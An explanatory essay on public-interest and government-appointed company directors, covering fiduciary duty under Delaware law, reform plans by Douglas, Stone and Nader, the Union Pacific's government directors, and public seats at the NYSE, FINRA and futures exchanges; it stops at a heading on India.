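# Public-interest and government-appointed directors on corporate boards

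## What a board does and the kinds of director it can have

A board of directors has final authority over a company's affairs. Shareholders usually elect its members, who choose the chief executive and oversee the managers. Some boards also include directors who are there to serve the interests of the public, the state or the workforce rather than those of the shareholders. *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed?* (Gelter and Helleringer, 2015) collects examples from several countries. German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest firms. In the United States, some financial institutions that fell behind on repaying their rescue money after the 2008 crisis had to let the Treasury appoint directors. More recently, people have proposed public seats on the boards of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Supporters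 of such seats hope that the directors who fill them will press interests that shareholders and managers might neglect. How far one director can do that depends on what boards do and on the rules of company law that bind every director.

### What boards decide and what they leave to managers

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference point. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. In a large company only the second is practical, since most directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. They set strategy, the annual budget and the pay of top executives, and they hire and fire the chief executive. They also approve large investments and acquisitions and decide how much risk the company should take. A few decisions, such as most mergers, also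 need shareholders' consent. Managers decide nearly everything else, including prices, staffing, contracts and when to release a product.

The power to dismiss the chief executive makes a board's other powers effective. Laster (2026) ruled on one such dismissal in the Delaware case *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. He owned about 28 percent of it, and his three sisters owned a little over 20 percent each. Over roughly five years, the sisters used their combined majority to put three outside directors on the five-member board. Those directors pressed him on budgets, succession and meeting his senior managers, with little success. The board suspended him in May 2025 and fired him that September, the Concord Monitor (2026) reported. Laster found that Demoulas was a good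 operator but upheld the dismissal because directors may also weigh a chief executive's refusal to accept oversight.

The sisters could do this because shareholders normally elect directors, with votes in proportion to their shares. Where thousands of small investors hold the shares, the election is often a formality in which they approve the board's own candidates. Gelter and Helleringer describe such a board as largely self-perpetuating. Where one owner or family dominates, that owner or family chooses the directors. Outsiders have no say in who sits on the board unless a statute, a contract or the company's charter (its founding document) gives them one.

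Boards do much of their work in committees of a few directors. An audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, a nomination committee looks for new directors, and another committee sets executive pay. Banks commonly have a risk committee too. A Delaware committee can exercise most of the full board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve a merger in the board's place. A director who is not on the relevant committee may therefore miss important discussions. At Market Basket, the three outside directors formed an executive committee of just themselves to keep the chief executive's remaining ally on the board out of their deliberations.

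American and British companies have a single board, on which executives and outsiders sit together. Germany splits the work between two boards. A management board of executives runs the company, and a supervisory board, which no executive may join, appoints and oversees the managers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that publishes principles of corporate governance, considers the exclusion of executives a strength because it makes the supervisory board more independent of management. The drawback is that supervisory directors are further removed from the business. They can replace managers and question their plans, but they do not help run the company and depend on the managers for most of their information about it.

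### The duty every director owes

Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone who looks after another's affairs. It has two parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves or someone else.

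Courts enforce the two parts, care and loyalty, very differently. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide to the law, judges step in over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter may excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. If a majority of the directors have no conflicting interest and they decide carefully and in good faith, the "business judgment rule" protects the decision even when it turns out badly. In the Demoulas case, a Delaware court called this standard "as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

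Loyalty also includes obeying the law. Directors may not have the company break it for profit, and they must make a real effort to find out whether managers comply. After two of Boeing's 737 Max airliners crashed, shareholders sued, claiming that the directors had not made that effort. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, they alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. The judge let the case go ahead, and the legal site JD Supra reported that it settled for $237.5 million.

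In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), the judge acknowledged the people who died and their families as the primary victims. But the judge said corporate law recognizes another set of victims, Boeing and its shareholders, who lost billions of dollars. The claim against the directors belonged to the company. Passenger safety was relevant because it was essential to Boeing's business. Families who wanted compensation for their own losses had to seek it through other branches of law.

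A director has the same duty no matter who chose them. A Delaware court reaffirmed this on April 30, 2026, in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*. An agreement among Footprint's investors gave the holders of its Class A shares a director on the board. A later financing moved those shares so far down the order of repayment that a $1.2 billion sale of the company would have returned 4 percent of their owners' original investment. Class A holders sued, arguing that "their" director had been bound to vote against deals that harmed them. The court disagreed. It held that a director serves the company and its shareholders as a body, and that a contract to favor one class would give the director conflicting duties. In September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) restated the rule as current guidance.

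Other countries word the duty more broadly. The OECD expects boards to take account of workers, creditors, customers and affected communities, but it also says a board should not act as an assembly of representatives. Gelter and Helleringer find this somewhat hypocritical, since the same legal systems let particular groups choose directors and then tell those directors not to represent them. They think the contradiction survives mainly because courts rarely examine a director's goals when there is no self-dealing. That seems right, and the courts' restraint gives a public-minded director more freedom in practice than the formal rule suggests.

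### Kinds of director

An independent director has no significant tie to the company's management. The director doesn't work for the company, has no close relative among its executives, and receives no income from it beyond the fee for serving. Many countries also call for some directors who are independent of the largest shareholders. Independence refers only to these ties, and an independent director still serves the company and its shareholders.

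A public-interest director, or public director, holds a seat that exists so that someone on the board considers the interests of the general public, whoever fills it. A government-appointed director is chosen by a public official or body, for any purpose and whether or not the state owns shares. People often confuse the two. If a finance ministry puts an official on a board to get its loan repaid, that official is a government-appointed director but not a public director.

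A constituency director is chosen by or for a defined group, such as workers, customers or borrowers. A nominee director is put forward by one shareholder or outside party, such as a venture capital fund or a bank, but still owes duties to the company. Gelter and Helleringer note that the British use "nominee" for what Americans call a constituency director. Delaware judges use "constituency director" more strictly, for a director who *must* put the group's interests first, and Delaware does not generally recognize constituency directors in that sense.

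A board observer may attend meetings and see the board papers but is not a director and has no vote. The contract that creates the position commonly lets the board ask the observer to leave when it discusses sensitive items.

Calder Ferries, an invented company that links a group of islands to the mainland, shows how these labels overlap. It has a single board of nine directors, and one observer.

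| Who sits there | Who made the choice | What to call them |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The board | Executive director |
| Three outsiders with no ties to the company | Shareholders, from the nomination committee's list | Independent |
| A partner in a fund that owns 30 percent | The fund, under a contract | Nominee |
| A deckhand | The workforce, by ballot | Constituency |
| A retired judge | The board, for a seat that the charter reserves for the public's interests | Public-interest and independent |
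| A former harbor master | The transport minister, under a statute that tells the appointee to consider the public | Government-appointed and public-interest |
| A finance ministry official | The ministry, until Calder repays a rescue loan | Government-appointed and nominee |
| A member of the islands' council | The council, under a contract | Observer |

All nine directors owe Calder the same duty. The judge and the harbor master also share a purpose, though different parties appointed them. The government appointed both the harbor master and the ministry official, but the two could easily disagree. If Calder proposes to cut its winter sailings to repay the loan faster, the official has a reason to support the plan and the harbor master has a reason to oppose it. The fund's partner might pass a test of independence from management but fail a test of independence from large shareholders.

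Real boards can be just as mixed. When Footprint's board approved the financing that led to the lawsuit, four investors had designated six of its ten directors. The others were the chief executive, the Class A director and two whom the court listed as "Common-Approved Directors."

### Information, voice and vote

A board seat can carry three separate powers. The first is access to information, through board papers, risk reports and the chance to question managers. The second is a voice, which lets the director object, ask for more work on a proposal or raise something that nobody else wanted to discuss. The third is a vote. Calder's observer has the first power and, if the chair allows it, some of the second.

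The vote is the easiest of the three to overrate. With all nine directors present, a motion at Calder needs five votes to pass, so the judge, the harbor master, the official and the deckhand could vote together and still lose five to four. A lone public director will mostly have to rely on being informed and speaking up. Having a vote still helps with this, because colleagues have more reason to answer someone whose vote they may need next month.

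Delaware law lets a company's charter give a particular director more or less than one vote, and lets the charter or bylaws require more than a simple majority. If Calder's bylaws required seven votes out of nine to close a route, any three directors could keep it open.

Governments can also influence a company without a board seat, for example through regulation. A regulator can order Calder to take an unsafe ship out of service without persuading any director, and the order binds the company within the limits the statute sets. But a regulator works from outside and often learns of a plan only after the company has settled on it. A director can hear of the plan while it is still a draft, but must then persuade the other directors.

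A golden share is a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions, typically a takeover or the sale of important assets. Its owner can block these decisions without attending a meeting, but the veto gives no say over others. Governments have often kept a golden share when they privatized a company, and some have attached board seats to it. France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine came with the right to appoint two directors, and the European Court of Justice struck it down in 2002 as a barrier to the free movement of capital. The court upheld a Belgian golden share that also carried two board appointments.

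### What a seat is worth

Directors differ mainly in four ways, the first of which is who appoints them. Appointers tend to choose people who share their outlook, and Gelter and Helleringer cite behavioral research suggesting that directors feel beholden to whoever appointed them.

Who can remove a director matters at least as much as who appoints them, since an appointer who can also dismiss the director, or decline to reappoint them, keeps influence over them throughout the term. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Where one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The seat itself may also be abolished. Footprint's investors amended their agreement to eliminate the Class A director,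 and the court found no implied promise that the position would last.

By law, a director serves the company unless a statute or charter explicitly provides otherwise. In practice, directors tend to serve whoever controls their appointment and removal.

Outside directors usually have less access to information than managers, and the OECD recommends giving them access to the internal auditor, the head of risk, and independent advice at the company's expense. Formal authority does not guarantee such access. In 2014, eleven years before the dismissal that Laster upheld, an earlier Market Basket board also fired Demoulas, partly because he had failed to give it information it had asked for. That board had a majority willing to dismiss him, whereas a lone public director would have had much less bargaining power.

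## The case for public directors and the objections to it

The other directors can outvote a lone public director, and managers can keep that director poorly informed. Supporters think the seat is worth having anyway. Their argument, which also lies behind the recent proposals for AI companies, has six premises:

1. Harm: a board's decisions can seriously hurt people outside the company.
2. Gap: regulators and courts often learn of such decisions too late to prevent the damage.
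3. Access: a director would learn of them in time.
4. Will: the director would then act for the public.
5. Power: by acting, the director would change the decision.
6. Cost: the gain exceeds the harm to candor, speed and business judgment in the boardroom.

The premises do not have to hold every time. Suppose access, will and power each hold in seven cases out of ten, independently of one another. A public director would then change about a third of the harmful decisions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), which could justify the seat if the harms were grave and the seat's drawbacks small. But if one premise never holds, the other two can't make up for it. A director who learns everything and always objects will change no decisions if colleagues have no reason to listen.

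### Three plans

William O. Douglas, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, began his argument in *Directors Who Do Not Direct* (Douglas, 1934) with how little ordinary directors knew about their companies. After the 1929 crash, a committee of the board of the Texas Corporation, an oil company, authorized help for officers and employees who had fallen into debt, and the resulting loans exceeded $2.5 million. The president told the company secretary not to report the decision to the full board, and several directors learned of it only when a committee of stockholders investigated. Some reformers wanted to replace outside directors with hired experts. Douglas objected that experts who work for the managers and have no vote cannot restrain those managers.

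By 1939 Douglas was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. In a speech to bankers in Fort Worth, Douglas (1939) estimated that an outside director might spend no more than twelve or fifteen hours a year in board meetings. As an alternative, he suggested a "paid director," a salaried professional whose only business would be serving on a few boards. This director would visit warehouses to check the inventory as well as read statements about it. Stockholders would elect the paid director, who would mainly protect their interests but also represent the general public.

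Douglas saw little tension between the two jobs because he believed that the interests of all social groups coincide in the long run. If they don't, a director elected by stockholders has an obvious reason to put stockholders first. Douglas also proposed that industry adopt the plan voluntarily, not through legislation, so a company that disliked the plan could ignore it.

Christopher Stone, a law professor in California, wanted the government to choose public directors. His book *Where the Law Ends* (1975) builds on an account of why ordinary law fails to control companies. *The Conscience of a Corporation* (Hirschtick, 1976), a review of the book, sets out that account. A fine falls on the company and seldom on the manager who made the decision. Prosecutors struggle to identify that manager, partly because employees tend not to report bad news to their superiors. For example, a division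 that headquarters judges on its profits may keep quiet about a worrying test result. And although the law can forbid particular acts, it can't punish people for failing to do as well as they could.

Stone proposed two kinds of public director. A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint "general public directors" to the largest companies (262 companies on 1973 figures), with more seats at bigger firms. They would work half-time and have a staff. Their nine functions would include checking that the company obeyed the law, acting as a sort of conscience for it, and running a hotline for employees who had noticed a problem. Courts or agencies would appoint "special public directors" to companies that kept breaking the law, or to industries with a particular problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. These directors would concentrate on the problem they were appointed to address.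 Stone also wanted to remove executives from the board and send the remaining directors much more information.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with Green and Seligman, proposed the third plan in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976). Every company above a certain size would need a charter from the federal government instead of from a state such as Delaware. The charter would require a board of full-time outside directors with their own staff. Shareholders would elect them, but managers would no longer nominate the candidates. Each director would oversee one area, such as employee welfare, consumer protection, the environment or compliance with the law, and all would share a general duty to see that the company was run profitably.

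The ban on nominations by managers addressed a problem Douglas had described in 1934. Most small shareholders sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else vote for them, and whoever collects the proxies picks the board. Douglas had considered letting a government commission control the process but doubted that any commission was wise enough to judge the qualities good management requires. Stone's plan depends on roughly that kind of commission. The Nader plan avoids this difficulty, but it leaves the public's interests to directors who need shareholders' votes to keep their jobs.

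### Objections

By 1977 the idea of public directors had enough support that Alfred Conard, a law professor at Michigan, thought lawyers could no longer ignore it. In *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, he urged them to work out why, and how far, they favored or opposed it. Many opponents denied that harm to outsiders entitles the public to a place on the board, though few denied that companies can cause such harm.

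Part of that dispute was about history. Nader had quoted an 1896 address which held that corporations began as arms of the state, created to serve public ends. Karmel (1978), then an SEC commissioner, singled out the passage in a speech on corporate governance. If the state created companies for its own purposes, it can presumably attach conditions to their charters. *Thinking Straight About Reform* (1977) argued that incorporating a business amounted to filing a document with a state official and naming some directors and investors. Robert Hessen, a historian, wrote a book defending the corporation's right to exist and operate freely against Nader's criticisms. The reformers don't need the historical claim, though. Legislatures also regulate partnerships and sole traders, which are not considered arms of the state, so their authority to require public seats matters less than whether the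 seats would work.

A more damaging objection is to the gap premise. Seligman, one of the reformers, later acknowledged a version of it in *Framing the Issues* (2023), which says that companies meet many social goals simply by complying with regulation, without any change in who sits on the board. Seligman still sees a special case for some kinds of board diversity, including seats for women and underrepresented minorities. The usual reply to the objection is that much harm is lawful. Mark Green, another of Nader's co-authors, pointed out in 1980 that the law leaves companies a huge range of choices, including where to put a plant and what to produce. That is true, but it supports public directors only where a legislature could not sensibly write a rule, because a rule binds every company, while a director has to win the argument at each one.

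The reformers' own evidence casts doubt on the premise that a board seat gives a public director access to information. Nader, Green and Seligman cite a 1971 survey of 474 industrial firms in which only 21 percent sent directors marketing data before meetings and 11 percent sent them no data at all. They also describe Penn Central, the largest American railroad, whose board never saw a capital budget and approved new contracts for eight executives six hours before the company filed for bankruptcy in 1970. This evidence shows that boards needed reform, but it also suggests that a public director who simply joined such a board would have known as little as the other directors.

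Boards have improved since then, but *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon 2019) still describes directors of public companies as thinly informed and short of resources. Stone's proposed staff, half-time job and hotline would address this by bringing in information that managers have not selected. Without similar measures, the access premise looks weak.

The main legal objection to the will premise comes from shareholder-primacy writers, who hold that directors must put shareholders first. Yosifon (2026), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, treats it as settled that directors of an ordinary American company have a duty not to sacrifice its profits for any other goal. A public director who voted to do so would breach that duty. A statute can change the duty for particular seats or companies, and even without one, directors have some room because courts are reluctant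 to examine their motives. That room helps a director who can argue that caution also serves the company, as it often does when the company risks a lawsuit or damage to its reputation, but it doesn't help much when harming the public is profitable and likely to remain so.

Public directors may also come to see things as the managers do. The Nation's *To Guarantee Corporate Responsibility, Open the Boardroom Door* proposes a stricter version of the paid director to prevent this. The SEC would license these directors after an exam, assign them to companies and move them to a different board every three years. All public companies would pay into a fund for the directors' salaries, perhaps at a tenth of one percent of revenue. The article calls this a tiny tax, but a company with revenue of $10 billion would owe $10 million a year. Rotation may also remove directors when they have only just learned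 the business.

Leon Sullivan's experience at General Motors bears on whether public directors have the will and the power to challenge management. Sullivan, a Baptist minister, was the company's first Black director and, according to Nader, Green and Seligman, its only "public interest" director. In 1971 he became the first General Motors director to speak against management at an annual meeting, when he supported an Episcopal Church proposal that the company leave South Africa, which was then under apartheid. Managers had chosen Sullivan, so evidently the directors they choose are not always loyal to them. But General Motors stayed in South Africa until 1986.

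Some defenders of public seats would keep them even if they failed to change decisions. Stone thought the directors would be justified even if they only served as a nagging reminder of the company's obligations. Jones and Goldberg (1982), in *Governing the Large Corporation*, argued that because large companies make decisions that affect all of society, public directors would make corporate power more legitimate and more compatible with democracy, whether or not companies behaved better. This argument replaces the power premise with a claim about legitimacy. But public directors who reassured people without protecting them could weaken support for regulation that would protect them.

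In a 1973 article in the *Boston University Law Review*, the law professor Phillip Blumberg argued that directors who represented special interests would bring those interests' quarrels into the boardroom and turn the board into a political body. Managers might then settle important questions outside the boardroom, which would defeat the purpose of having such directors. The objection applies most clearly to constituency directors. It applies less clearly to Stone's general public directors, who would not answer to any faction, and to the Nader plan, under which the same shareholders would elect every director.

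Boards may also have had little candor to lose. The Harvard researcher Myles Mace interviewed hundreds of executives and directors, and Nader, Green and Seligman drew on the results. Directors considered it bad manners to challenge the president, and one executive said that boards went along with management 999 times out of a thousand. A public director could hardly have spoiled frank debate on such a board, though the risk is more serious on a modern board that does argue with its chief executive.

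### The Union Pacific's government directors

Congress had tried government-appointed directors on a large company more than a century before Stone's book. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 created the Union Pacific Railroad to build the eastern part of the first transcontinental line. The government gave the company land and lent it between $16,000 and $48,000 in bonds for each mile of track, depending on the terrain. To oversee this support, the President appointed two directors, who served with at least thirteen elected by the stockholders. The government directors could not own stock in the company.

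A second act, in 1864, raised the number of government directors to five on a board of twenty and gave them unusually strong rights. At least one had to sit on every committee. They were to visit the line as often as necessary, answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions about the work, and report anything else the department ought to know. On paper, they had better access than most later reformers asked for. But they had no staff, and the board they were supposed to watch set their pay.

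The fraud was in the railroad's construction contracts. Thomas Durant, the railroad's vice president, and other insiders controlled a construction company called Crédit Mobilier, so they could have the railroad overpay for its track and keep the difference. Peter Dey, the chief engineer, had estimated that the first stretch would cost about $30,000 a mile. In 1864 the railroad agreed to pay $50,000 a mile, under a contract that soon passed to Crédit Mobilier, and Dey resigned in protest. A House committee later put the insiders' total profit at nearly $44 million, counting securities at face value. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated it at between $13 million and $16.5 million. The losers were the railroad's other investors and the government, whose loan ranked behind the railroad's mortgage bonds.

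The government directors could inspect the track, but the acts gave them no right to see the books of Crédit Mobilier, where the profit was. Still, one of them, an engineer named Jesse Williams, sent the Secretary of the Interior an estimate of the line's construction cost in 1868, after most of the track had been laid. His estimate was far below what the company could raise from its government and mortgage bonds.

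Another government director, James Brooks, joined in the fraud. Brooks, a congressman from New York, took the post in 1867 and soon obtained Crédit Mobilier shares, which he put in his son-in-law's name. Oakes Ames, a congressman from Massachusetts and one of the scheme's leaders, sold shares to other members of Congress on favorable terms. So some of the people in government who might have acted on the directors' reports were making money from the fraud. Without the government's support, the five government directors had only their votes, and the stockholders' directors outnumbered them three to one. The scandal became public in 1872, when the *New York Sun* printed letters from a disgruntled investor's lawsuit. The House censured Brooks and Ames in 1873.

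Herman Schwartz returned to this history in a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article because Congress had just revived the use of government-appointed directors for Comsat, a satellite company. The President appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors, an arrangement that *Public Law 91-3* later kept. Schwartz doubted that such directors would do much to protect the public, particularly since Congress had not made clear how their job differed from the other twelve directors' job.

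The Union Pacific is an imperfect test of the case for public directors, because its government directors were there largely to protect a loan and Congress gave them neither the staff nor the secure pay that Stone later thought necessary. Of Stone's proposals, the hotline might have helped most. Dey knew in 1864 that the price was too high, four years before Williams sent in his estimate, but neither act gave employees a way to warn the government directors.

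## Who counts as public: stock exchanges and self-regulatory bodies

The Union Pacific's government directors could not own stock in the railroad. Most later rules about public directors also list disqualifying ties and treat anyone without those ties as public. The main attraction of such a rule is that a nominating committee can apply it by reading a résumé. But someone with no ties to stockbrokers may also have no interest in the people who buy stocks, so passing the test is weak evidence for the will premise, that the director would act for the public.

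Stock exchanges have been trying to define "public" for longer than almost anyone. Many are self-regulatory organizations, private bodies that make and enforce rules for their own industry under a regulator's oversight. Brokers who run such a body may be tempted to go easy on one another at their customers' expense, and public seats on the board are meant to counter that.

### The New York Stock Exchange

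Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange from 1930 to 1935, stole securities to keep his failing brokerage firm in business. He took them from customers and from a fund the exchange kept for the families of dead members. The firm collapsed in March 1938, and Whitney went to prison. The SEC under Douglas had already been pressing the exchange to reorganize, and a committee had recommended public seats in January. After the scandal the members agreed. The public got three seats on a board of thirty, according to *FINRA Governance Review*, a 2017 report by Stoltmann and Edwards for an association of lawyers who represent investors.

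One of the three was Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago. He argued that the exchange should investigate which of its members had known about Whitney's thefts and kept quiet. The other governors refused, and Hutchins resigned within a year of taking the seat.

The exchange gave the public many more seats in 1972. In the late 1960s brokers had fallen so far behind on their paperwork that many firms failed, and the exchange asked William McChesney Martin, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to suggest reforms. It then replaced its board with one of 21 directors: ten from the public, ten from the securities industry and a full-time chairman. If the public directors agreed, they needed only the chairman's vote to win. But "public" mostly meant "from outside the securities business," and many of the people who qualified ran large companies listed on the exchange,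 which paid it fees and had to follow its listing rules.

By 2003 the board had 27 members, of whom twelve were public directors, twelve came from the industry and three were executives of the exchange. That August the exchange disclosed that it was paying its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, $139.5 million. Roughly $52 million of this was retirement benefits, $48 million was past bonuses and $40 million was the balance of a savings plan.

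The public directors were not outvoted on the payout, and one of them, the former New York State comptroller H. Carl McCall, was chairing the pay committee when the exchange agreed to it. Dan Webb, a former federal prosecutor hired by the exchange to investigate, found that Grasso had influenced who sat on that committee. The committee had compared his pay with that of executives at much larger financial companies. It had also raised his bonuses without tracking their effect on his pension, which depended on his annual pay, so each increase also raised the eventual payout, and many directors did not know the total.

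Industry directors also had reason not to object because Grasso's staff regulated their firms. That reason did not apply to the public directors, but several were chief executives themselves and may have considered such high pay normal. Kenneth Langone, who had chaired the pay committee until that June, maintained that Grasso had earned the money and that the directors knew what they were approving.

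In September 2003 the board voted 13 to 7 to ask Grasso to resign. New York's attorney general sued to recover part of his pay but lost in 2008, after the state's courts held that the attorney general lacked the authority to bring or continue the claims. Grasso kept the money, though the courts never ruled that the pay had been reasonable.

Meanwhile the exchange had rebuilt its board. John Reed, the interim chairman, persuaded members to accept eight outside directors with no ties to brokerage firms, and moved the industry's representatives to a separate advisory board. The head of regulation began reporting to a committee of outside directors, and the exchange split the jobs of chairman and chief executive. These changes addressed the industry's influence and the chief executive's excessive say over his own overseers, but did less to establish whose interests the outside directors should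 serve.

### FINRA's public majority

The other big American self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had its own scandal in the 1990s. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market, where prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large stocks almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so a customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 at a gap of one eighth. Stoltmann and Edwards recount that the NASD had known the facts for a substantial time without protecting investors.

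In August 1996 the SEC found that dealers had exercised undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), one of the settlement's 14 undertakings required substantial public and non-industry representation in the NASD's governance. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the country's brokerage firms.

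FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* call its directors governors and sort them into two main kinds, industry and public. An industry governor is, or was within the past year, an officer, employee, controlling person or non-independent director of a broker or dealer. People who work or consult for a self-regulatory organization, or did so within the past year, also count as industry. A public governor is anyone else who has no "material business relationship" with a broker, a dealer or a self-regulatory organization. FINRA's chief executive belongs to neither group.

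The one-year limit is short enough that a brokerage executive who retires in June can become a public governor the following July, provided no material relationship remains. The by-laws do not define "material," so someone has to decide whether, for example, a large holding of the old firm's shares would count.

Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Ten seats belong to the industry and one to the chief executive, so the board needs at least eleven public governors. This gives the minimum of 22 members stated in the *Election Notice* (2026); the maximum is 25. Brokerage firms, voting in groups by firm size, elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from candidates that a nominating committee recommends. That committee must have at least as many public governors as industry governors.

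The public does not choose any of FINRA's public governors. When FINRA was being set up, the Massachusetts securities regulator called this a fundamental flaw and proposed that groups representing investors, such as AARP and the Consumer Federation of America, help select them. Stoltmann and Edwards add that when the nominating committee is evenly split, a single public governor who sides with the industry can give it a majority.

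Stoltmann and Edwards reviewed the governors then in office and had concerns about five of the thirteen who qualified as public, including Eileen Murray, co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. A hedge fund executive could be a public governor of FINRA but could not, under FINRA's own rules, be a public arbitrator in the service it runs for disputes between investors and brokers. Stoltmann and Edwards are not neutral, since their association's members earn their living by suing brokers, but the mismatch between FINRA's two definitions does not depend on their opinion.

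The case for FINRA's looser standard is that a board that regulates brokers needs some members who understand trading, and those people have usually worked in finance. Governors who knew nothing about trading would have to rely on FINRA's staff or on their industry colleagues. But as Stoltmann and Edwards point out, some people know the business from the customer's side. They proposed five candidates, including two law professors who had run clinics for investors and a former head of employee benefits regulation.

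On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public governors. The smallest board would have five public governors and seven from the industry, and the largest would have nine public governors and ten from the industry. The industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve for nine years in a row instead of six.

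Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA argues the reasons for the 1996 rule no longer apply. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict at the center of the scandal. FINRA's professional staff now control enforcement decisions, and the SEC oversees the whole organization. FINRA also expects a board with more industry members to make better use of their expertise. It has separately asked the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking on its board's makeup.

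The sale of Nasdaq weakens the original case, but FINRA still writes and enforces rules for the firms that would control its board, and much of the harm from lax rules still falls on customers. The industry also has a say under the present arrangement. *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board reelected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, as its chair. The chair presides over meetings and can put items on the agenda.

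### Futures exchanges and a professor

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at a set price on a later date. In 2006 the CFTC proposed that at least half of an exchange's directors be public. The final standard in CFTC (2007) lowered this minimum to 35 percent but required a regulatory oversight committee made up entirely of public directors.

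The standard is a "safe harbor". An exchange that follows it in full satisfies the legal duty to minimize conflicts of interest, but exchanges may try to satisfy that duty in another way. In 2024 the CFTC proposed making the 35 percent minimum for public directors a binding rule. The standard gives public directors a minority of the votes on most business but all of the votes on the committee that oversees regulation. A public director who cares mainly about enforcement may prefer control of that committee to a few extra seats on the full board.

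The CFTC's *Conflicts of Interest in Self-Regulation and Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2009) settled the definition of a public director. The exchange's board must find, on the record, that the person has no relationship with the exchange that could reasonably affect their judgment. Some relationships disqualify a person automatically, such as working for the exchange, being an officer or director of a member firm, or receiving more than $100,000 a year from the exchange for legal, accounting or consulting services. These tests cover the past year and also apply to close relatives.

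Suppose a finance professor named Helen Marsh earns $250,000 a year from her university and another $150,000 advising the head of trading at a bank that owns a brokerage firm. Could she fill a public seat?

A consultant to a bank that has a brokerage firm could probably serve as a public governor of FINRA. She is not an officer, director or employee of a broker, and FINRA's definitions of "broker" and "dealer" exclude banks. Her consulting would make her an industry governor only if the client were a self-regulatory organization. If she advised the bank's brokerage firm directly, her eligibility would depend on whether FINRA considered the relationship material.

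She would also pass the CFTC's automatic tests, even if the bank were a member of the futures exchange, because a consultant is not an officer or director and the $100,000 limit applies to payments from the exchange, not from its members. The exchange's board would still have to make its general finding about her judgment.

Nasdaq has a stricter by-law. It classifies a director as industry if they get 20 percent or more of their professional income from serving the officers or staff of a company that owns at least half of a broker. Marsh gets 37.5 percent of hers that way ($150,000 of $400,000), so she would count as an industry director. If she cut her fees to $60,000, they would be 19 percent of her income and this clause would no longer apply to her. Nasdaq also has an intermediate category, the "non-industry" director, which includes executives of companies listed on the exchange. The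 New York exchange called such executives public for decades.

Marsh's classification under the three tests does not depend on anything she has done for investors. It would be the same whether she had spent years exposing hidden fees or defending them in court.

### Composition drift

Public members can also develop ties after they are appointed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) call one version of this worry "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary on proposals for a FINRA-style body to oversee AI. In composition drift, shifts in public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities, even though the number of public seats stays the same. They note that the concern persists at FINRA but offer no evidence that drift has occurred.

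Stoltmann and Edwards give the best example. Carol Anthony Davidson became a public governor of FINRA in 2013. A year later he joined the board of Legg Mason, an asset manager that owned a FINRA member firm and relied on brokers to sell many of its funds. He bought 3,000 Legg Mason shares in July 2016 and by June 2017 held nearly 15,000, worth more than $500,000, but FINRA continued to classify him as public.

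William Heyman joined the NASD's board as an industry governor in 2003. The NASD relabeled him "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance group throughout. Stoltmann and Edwards could not find out why. Heyman had left Citigroup, which owned a large brokerage, in 2002, so the NASD may have decided that this tie was old enough to ignore. If so, the label changed because his conflicts were fading, and his case is not an example of drift.

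FINRA requires governors to update the information behind their classification at least once a year and to report any change immediately. But a governor who no longer fits the classification loses the seat only if staying would also break the rules on the board's makeup. If the board had thirteen public and ten industry governors and one public governor took a job at a brokerage, it would then have twelve public and eleven industry governors. On a literal reading of the rules, that governor might keep the seat because public governors would still outnumber industry governors.

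Both cases concern ties, but neither shows that those ties changed a governor's vote. Measuring drift would require a record of every public governor's outside interests, year by year, and of how each one voted. The SEC has not been collecting this information. In 2012 it told Congress's auditors that it had checked whether FINRA's board had the required numbers but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals. Drift is plausible, and Davidson's case shows how it can start, but nobody has established how common it is or whether it affects decisions.

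### India's public interest directors

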